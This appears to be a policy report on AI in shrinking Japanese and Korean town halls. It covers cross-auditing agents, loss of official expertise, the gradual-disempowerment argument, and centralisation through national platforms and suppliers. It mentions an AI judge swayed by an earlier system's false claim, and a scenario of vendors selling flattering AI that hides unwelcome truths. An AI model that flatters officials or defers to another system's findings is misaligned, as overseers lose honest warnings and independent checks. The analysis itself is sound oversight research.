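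A participant in the July meeting suggested considering systems in which AIs audit and inspect each other, because people alone may no longer be able to supervise AI as it becomes more advanced. An AI auditor could read every case, which no small town's staff could do, but the system it was auditing might influence it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence.

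It would be safer for the second system to reach its own result before it sees the first one's. Simply telling it to ignore earlier findings has a drawback, because some of them are helpful corrections. For calculations, a municipality can instead use a short rule-based program, for example to recalculate a child allowance from the children's dates of birth and flag any draft with a different amount. The program will not misapply the rule in the same way as a language model, and an official can test it on a few dozen known cases. However, it would not catch an error in the dates of birth.

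A town that relies on several agents should also have a person check some of the cases where the agents agree. If staff check only the disagreements, they won't learn how often the agents agree on a wrong answer.

### When experienced officials retire

All these safeguards need somebody who can recognise a wrong answer. In Japan, many of the people who can do this will retire by around 2040. AI could preserve some of their knowledge, but it could also stop their successors from acquiring it.

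One participant in the July meeting thought AI could be a useful store for the unwritten knowledge of public offices. The Japanese interior ministry's plans for public assistance work also include AI that helps train caseworkers, prepare discussions of difficult cases and write manuals. When a small town's only tax specialist leaves, her successor may have nobody to ask, so a searchable record of how she handled awkward cases could help a lot.

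But such a record contains only what the specialist could explain and somebody thought to write down. It also goes out of date. If a tax rule changes in 2033, the AI may keep recommending what she did in 2028, and her successor needs to understand the old practice to see why it no longer applies.

New officials have usually gained this understanding by doing routine cases, the work that AI is most likely to take over. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research in which people who had fluent help from AI felt they understood a lot but learned the least. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that automation bias undermines competence by discouraging people from actively reasoning and checking. Neither deals with retirement in town halls, so it is uncertain how quickly officials would lose their skills. The problem is likely to be worse in small places, because a clerk who sees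 100 cases a year already gets little practice.

In the example of 4,000 benefit decisions, suppose the experienced reviewer who catches 80% of errors retires, and a successor who has never made these decisions without AI catches 50%. The number of errors left after review rises from 16 to 40. The AI makes no more errors than before, the review still takes 667 hours, and an official still approves every file, so the municipality might not notice any change unless it tested the new reviewer on cases with known mistakes.

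Staff could keep their skills by doing some cases by hand before looking at the AI's answer. At 30 minutes each, 100 of the 4,000 cases would take 50 hours a year. Those cases would also test the AI more fairly, because its recommendation could not have influenced the official. She would be better prepared to take over if the service failed in the week when decisions were due.

A village with 100 cases a year could do ten by hand in five hours, but ten cases are too few to make anyone an expert. It would do better to share the work with its neighbours, as many small villages already share the panels that review care levels for older people. Recently retired officials could join the shared team for a few days a month to go through cases with younger staff and explain why an answer that looks right is wrong.

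## Does decision-making power pass to AI, or to central government and suppliers?

Officials who stop checking an AI system's recommendations lose real authority, but it isn't obvious who gains it. The AI's output may now determine what happens, but that output depends on whoever chose the software, wrote its instructions and decided which documents it searches. For a small town, those people usually work elsewhere.

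### The case for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, make the best-known argument that people could lose power to AI without a sudden takeover. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Economies and states have served people partly because they could not work without them. A government that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.
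2. AI becomes a cheaper or better alternative in more and more of this work, and competition pushes institutions to use it.
3. Institutions then have less reason to look after people. People also lose the informal influence that comes from doing the work, such as the chance to object, delay or resign.
4. Voting and other formal controls weaken too, because politicians rely on AI for advice and AI does more of the work of writing laws and carrying them out.
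5. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and politics reinforce each other until people can no longer reverse them.

None of this requires a change in the law or an AI that seeks power. David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argued in an interview recorded in August 2025 that humanity faces a high risk of this outcome. On this view, people could lose control even if every AI did exactly what they told it to do. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) extends the argument to AI that people can still switch off. Duvenaud, Kulveit and two of their co-authors advised that project, so it is not independent support.

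The argument is about whole economies and states, but it can also be applied to a town hall. Suppose a mayor wants to close the clinic in an outlying district, and the welfare official who has to write the proposal thinks this is cruel. She can argue with him, work slowly, warn an assembly member or resign. He has a reason to listen, because he may never find another welfare official. If AI can write the proposal, he no longer needs her help. His legal powers stay the same, but the district loses someone who would have spoken up for it.

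A shrinking town may turn to AI because nobody applied for a job, even without the competition that pushes companies to replace staff.

### Critics and replies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online post, accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. It argues that if AI is aligned, meaning that it does what the people in charge of it intend, those who own it or govern the leading countries can ask it whether their plans would make them lose control. They would therefore keep their power, which would be concentrated among a few people. The author guesses that this, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is about ten times more likely than a future where AI is aligned and everybody still loses power. That estimate comes from rough notes written after a couple of days' reading.

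The post also objects that handing decisions to AI can be good, since people are often selfish or incompetent. It adds that if the process is gradual, people will understand the problem better as it develops and can respond then. Both points have some merit in local government. A village with no lawyer may make better decisions with AI, and it can learn from the mistakes of towns that started earlier.

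*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* then offers the best reply it can to these objections. Companies might find that customers prefer AI that flatters them, and stop selling AI that tells unwelcome truths. Governments might prefer flattering AI too, so nobody would receive a warning. The paper considers this scenario coherent but still fairly unlikely, because companies have strong reasons of their own to want accurate answers. Vendors of municipal software could face the same temptation on a smaller scale. If a mayor has set an unrealistic population target, a vendor whose program helps him defend it may be more likely to have its contract renewed than one whose program keeps showing that the target is wrong.

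In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the sociological criticism that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protests, political conflict and changes of mind. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. People may also react to what they expect AI to do long before it can do it, so the conflict could start early.

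Japan already has examples of this kind of resistance. The governor of Tottori, a shrinking prefecture of about 530,000 people, banned ChatGPT from policymaking, and the national government postponed its child-protection tool after experienced staff disagreed with most of the tool's scores. These cases only partly support Jedlička, because Tottori later introduced generative AI and a village with one IT official could not have tested the child-protection tool.

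### How the argument fits a shrinking town

A small town hall serves its residents only partly because it needs their work. Many small Japanese towns receive more money from the national government than from local taxes, so they already depend less on their residents' earnings than a national government does. They still pay attention to residents. For example, Nishiawakura, a shrinking village of about 1,300 people in Okayama Prefecture, rewrote its forestry policy after a resident commented on the draft plan. Elections, legal duties and personal acquaintance explain this better than the need for residents' work.

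A shrinking town also needs people for things other than office work. A school needs children to stay open and a volunteer fire brigade needs adults who can carry a hose, and AI cannot replace either group. Nishiawakura can reach its population target only if young families choose to live there, so it has a strong reason to treat them well.

AI has not replaced many officials so far, since Japanese towns and villages hired more people in fiscal 2024 than four years earlier. The argument will matter more around 2040, when a large generation of officials retires. If a town then uses AI to cover half of its posts, fewer people inside the town hall will know what is going on and be able to object. The mayor would be the first to gain, because he could have a proposal to close the clinic written in an hour without needing anyone on his staff to agree to write it.

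Residents would still have ways to stop a mayor who relies too much on AI. Only people can hold elected office in Japan and South Korea, so voters can replace him, and the assembly can refuse to pay for the AI service. Removing a mayor is in some ways easier in a small place. Japanese residents can force a vote on it if a third of the electorate signs a petition. In a village with 900 voters, that means 300 signatures, which a few determined people could collect by going door to door. They normally have to wait until the mayor has been in office for a year, but not if he won unopposed, as many village mayors do. However, other voters can inspect the list of signatures, so the mayor's relatives can find out who signed.

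In a depopulating town, it is harder to find someone to replace the mayor, and harder still to replace the AI. Suppose a town of 3,000 people has 40 officials and uses AI for tax and benefit work that would take them 4,000 hours a year, and voters elect a mayor who has promised to remove the AI. The work would take just over two full-time officials. If only five of the current staff know how to do it, each would have to work 800 extra hours a year, over 40% more than normal. New recruits usually start in April and would have to learn the job from the same five people, so the new mayor would probably break the promise.

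This supports the claim that people can lose control of AI they can still switch off. But the town would be in much the same position if a contractor or the prefecture had done the work. Any outside help becomes hard to give up once nobody in the town knows how to do the work without it. With AI, as with a contractor, the town then depends on the people who provide the service.

### Platforms run by larger governments

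Japan's national government is becoming one of these providers. According to slides from 総務省, Japan's interior ministry, the trial that gives municipalities some of the data behind Gennai is part of a plan to automate answers to some of the questions they send to ministries. An official who is unsure whether a rule allows a payment may now have to phone the prefecture, which may have to ask the ministry. With Gennai's data, she could search for the answer herself. The Digital Agency plans to report on the trial around autumn 2027. Before offering the service more widely, the government will consider whether it is practical, what it would save and who should pay.

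This could save a small town days of waiting, but it could also make advice look like an instruction. Since reforms in 2000, Japanese municipalities have been free to depart from much ministry guidance. Suppose a ministry notice recommends taxi vouchers for people over 75. A village with no bus could lawfully offer them from the age of 70, but a clerk whose search returns the notice may assume that 75 is the minimum age. The national officials who chose the documents would then have influenced the village's decision without ordering anything. They can do this over the phone today, but a search tool would give the same answer to every town at once. Labelling each document in the tool as law or advice would help.

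Some local leaders want the national government to go further. In June 2026 the mayor of Ichinomiya, a slowly shrinking city of about 375,000 in Aichi Prefecture, told a meeting on shared digital systems that municipalities were all experimenting with AI separately. He feared they would later have to standardise it with great effort, as they are now doing with their core systems. He had read that Japan's financial regulator was developing a customer-service AI that regional banks could use, and wondered why the interior ministry could not do the same for municipalities. He stressed that this was his personal opinion and said he planned to ask other mayors for theirs. His view may not be typical, but it shows that power can move to the centre because local governments ask for it.

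The mayor's proposal would prevent a lot of duplicated work, but it would also make mistakes harder to notice. An official whose town uses different software from its neighbours may notice that only her town keeps rejecting a certain kind of application. If all the towns use the same system, they will probably all make the same mistake.

Tokyo, which is growing and has about 14 million people, could influence how its municipalities use AI through the shared platform it plans to build. Its AI strategy sorts uses into blue (low risk, so use actively), yellow (use actively but carefully) and red (wait for the technology and law to develop). The strategy applies to Tokyo's own offices, but if Tokyo builds tools only for uses marked blue or yellow, the strategy will also affect what Hinohara, a shrinking mountain village of about 1,900 people on Tokyo's western edge, can do with AI.

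National bodies are also likely to influence how much freedom AI agents have in town halls. The interior ministry's study group will discuss giving agents some autonomy, according to Jiji Press. It will also consider what kind of shared platform small municipalities could use easily. A village could set stricter limits than the group recommends only if the software supports them.

In South Korea, whoever maintains the legal database behind the national platform's law assistant has some influence over how officials in every county interpret the law. But a county could use the platform to build a service that applies its own policies, if someone there has the time and skill.

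### The companies that supply town halls

Suppliers have some of the same influence. The four most common generative AI services in Japanese local government are products designed for municipalities: QommonsAI, LoGoAI Assistant, Jichitai AI zevo and exaBase. The survey by 総務省 allows a rough estimate of their combined share. Local governments reported about 1,743 services in total, and Microsoft's Copilot, which was not among the top four, accounted for 153 of them. Each of the leading four must therefore have at least 153:

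4 × 153 = 612, and 612 ÷ 1,743 = 35%

Four products account for at least about a third of the services, and probably more. Suppliers typically build such products on language models from a few large AI companies, which concentrates the market further. A change to one of those models could alter drafts in hundreds of town halls on the same day.

For now, most towns could switch suppliers without much trouble, because over three-quarters of the services have no customisation. Switching will become harder as towns connect AI to their own records. A supplier that has spent a year linking an agent to a town's register, tax and welfare systems can charge more when the contract ends, because a competitor would have to redo that work. A town can protect itself by requiring the supplier to hand over the data, instructions and procedure maps in a form that others can use.

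Consultants can have influence earlier. PwC Consulting is helping Japan's interior ministry run its pilots in two shrinking cities, Hamamatsu (population about 780,000) and Kobe (about 1.5 million). If the results become a national template, a village of 1,000 may receive a process designed by a ministry, a consultancy and two big cities. That process will probably work better than anything the village could design, but it may include checks that the village has no staff to do.

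Neither a ministry nor a supplier has complete control over what the AI produces. A company can choose a model and write its instructions, but it cannot predict every answer. When a program refuses a widow's claim because it misread her pension record, no supplier or minister wanted that outcome. The town hall can therefore lose some authority that nobody else gains. The argument for gradual disempowerment is strongest in such cases, although an unintended error falls far short of government by AI.

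### Handing over duties and merging towns

A municipality short of staff can use AI, but it can also hand a duty to a neighbour or the prefecture, share it through a joint body, or merge. These older methods move formal authority, which no AI tool in use today does. A paper on water services by 鈴木崇弘, a law scholar at Kyushu University, explains the differences between two of the methods in the panel report from 自治総合センター. The table adds the others for comparison.

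| Arrangement in Japan | Who has formal authority | What the town's assembly can still do |
|---|---|---|
| AI service | The town | Question the mayor and refuse to pay for it |
| Substitute execution (another government does the work in the town's name) | The town, whose rules continue to apply | Oversee the work indirectly through the town |
| Delegation (another government takes over the duty) | The other government, which applies its own rules | Nothing directly |
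| Joint body | The joint body | Usually help choose members of its assembly |
| Merger | The new municipality | Nothing, because it no longer exists |

Under an arrangement called substitute execution, Nagano, a shrinking prefecture of about 2 million people, is reorganising the small water systems of Tenryū, a shrinking village of about 1,100, on the village's behalf. Tenryū keeps the legal authority, but it asked for help because it lacks the staff, so it may find it hard to disagree with the prefecture's engineers. A town that relies on AI has the same problem, but Tenryū can at least phone the engineers and ask them to explain their advice, and the prefecture answers to an elected governor.

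Small municipalities can also get help with planning. A change in the law made Japanese cities responsible for drawing up plans for the management of apartment blocks. In Miyagi, a shrinking prefecture of about 2.2 million, most of these blocks are in Sendai, a city of about 1.1 million with a roughly stable population. The prefecture's other cities had only a few blocks but still needed plans, so the prefecture had them write their plans jointly. Generative AI could also have drafted a plan for each city, but officials would not have learned from each other.

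Mergers reduce a village's influence far more. Japan cut the number of its municipalities from 3,232 in 1999 to 1,727 in 2010, mostly by encouraging small ones to merge. A village of 1,000 people might have its own mayor and eight assembly members. If it joins a city of 49,000 with a 20-seat assembly, its residents make up 2% of the new electorate, equivalent to less than half a seat. They might elect nobody, and the new mayor could close their school without needing any votes from the village.

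Even sharing one service involves political choices. In Kagawa, a shrinking prefecture of about 930,000 people, a single joint body now supplies almost all the water. One member of the expert panel warned that if only depopulated areas combine their water services, they will just create a larger area with high charges. Including a city would spread the cost, but its residents may object to paying for pipes in the mountains. An AI system can calculate the charges under each option, but it cannot decide who should pay.

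The 34th Local Government System Research Council, which advises Japan's prime minister, is considering how this system should work as the population falls. Its expert subcommittee first met on 18 February 2026. Its papers separate the exercise of a legal power from the routine work around it, which would let a town keep the power to decide while a prefecture, joint office or AI did the rest. In June the subcommittee looked at how the national government reviews rules that create unnecessary work. By September 2025 the government had revised about 8,000 provisions with requirements such as paper documents or in-person inspections. For example, Kimitsu, a shrinking city of about 79,000 in Chiba Prefecture, can now use drones to inspect bridges. Removing a duty altogether is sometimes the best way to help a small town, and only the national government can remove duties set by national law.

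Experts disagree about how far larger governments should step in. Another panel member noted that Japan's national and local governments have tried to stay out of each other's work since the decentralisation reforms. Recent laws on particular subjects let the national government or prefectures do more on behalf of places that cannot cope. The member suggested that it was time to assess this trend openly. Answering a related question, an official said the ministry wants each region to work out its own arrangements and does not want to impose them.

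北村 (2024), in *現代日本の地方自治システムの持続可能性*, recalls the economist Alan Peacock's argument that central governments expand their budgets in crises such as total war and gradually absorb local powers. Depopulation is much slower than a war, but it can put similar pressure on local governments. 田中 (2026), in *人口半減ショック 地域の新戦略*, presents proposals for local finance organised over wider areas and for government by large regional blocks. The Tokyo Foundation's *Future Local Government Architecture* project is considering whether Japan should keep separate prefectures and municipalities. All of these proposals could take some power away from small towns without giving any to AI.

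South Korea starts from larger municipalities and has changed them less. The OECD's *Adapting multi-level governance, finance, service and infrastructure provision to demographic change* describes its recent territorial mergers as gradual and minor. Residents have sometimes rejected proposed mergers. In 2013, voters in Wanju, then a growing county of about 86,000, turned down a merger with the neighbouring city of Jeonju.

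Current merger plans concern the tier above the municipalities. In January 2026, Gwangju, a metropolitan city of about 1.4 million, and South Jeolla, the surrounding province of about 1.8 million, agreed to pursue a merger with a target date of 1 July. Both are losing population. The national government promised extra money and powers to regions that merged. Boseong, a shrinking county of about 38,000 people in South Jeolla, would keep its elected governor and council. But its share of the region's population would fall from about 2.1% to 1.2%, so it may have less influence over regional spending. A stronger regional government could also take over work from Seoul, and its officials would be closer to Boseong than national officials are.

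### Five tests of who holds authority

To find out who really controls a decision, a resident or assembly member can ask five questions:

1. Who sets the agenda, meaning which cases and options people consider?
2. Who makes the decision?
3. Who can overrule it?
4. Who can remove the person or system that makes it?
5. Who sets the goals that the decision is supposed to serve?

The table applies them to an office use, a welfare use and a planning use, all in shrinking places. San'yō-Onoda, a city of about 60,000, developed a generative AI application with a private company and has used it fully since October 2023. The application drafts answers for the assembly using the city's bylaws and past minutes. Ulleung, a South Korean island county of about 9,000, receives the national list of households that may be in hardship. Nishiawakura used AI to process residents' comments and started its planning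 discussions with the results.

| Test | San'yō-Onoda: assembly answers | Ulleung: households in hardship | Nishiawakura: long-term plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Assembly members ask the questions, and AI influences what the answers cover | South Korea's welfare ministry, through a statistical model | Residents and officials, with themes partly from AI |
| Decision | Mayor | County officials, in the governor's name | Mayor and assembly |
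| Overruling | Officials and the mayor can rewrite a draft, and members can challenge the answer | Officials can visit people who are not on the list, and residents can appeal against a refusal | Officials can change the themes, and the assembly can refuse to fund projects |
| Removal | Voters can replace the mayor, and the city can stop using the application | Voters can replace the governor, but only national bodies can replace the model | Voters can replace the mayor and assembly, and the village can stop using AI |
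| Goals | Mayor | Mainly the welfare ministry and national law | The village, within national law |

AI influences the agenda in all three places, but people set the goals and make the decisions. Ulleung's officials have the least control over the system they use, but most of the power they lack belongs to the ministry in Sejong, and still would if national civil servants compiled the list by hand. Nishiawakura keeps more control than the larger county because it chose its own question, wrote its own plan and can stop using AI at any time.

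The tests show who can overrule a decision, but not whether anyone does. If San'yō-Onoda's mayor reads out every draft unchanged, the AI's influence grows while the entries in the table stay the same. The city could check for this by comparing a sample of drafts with the answers he gave. If officials never change anything important, an assembly member should ask them to explain a few answers without looking at the draft.

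The policy service that Hitachi Systems plans to sell municipalities would do more to change who decides, because it could influence a municipality's goals as well as its agenda. If it measured a village's success by the number of people who move in, it might keep recommending grants for newcomers while the village loses the bus that elderly residents need. The village could reduce this risk by agreeing on its own measures of success at a public meeting before it sees the supplier's, and by letting the assembly change them every year.
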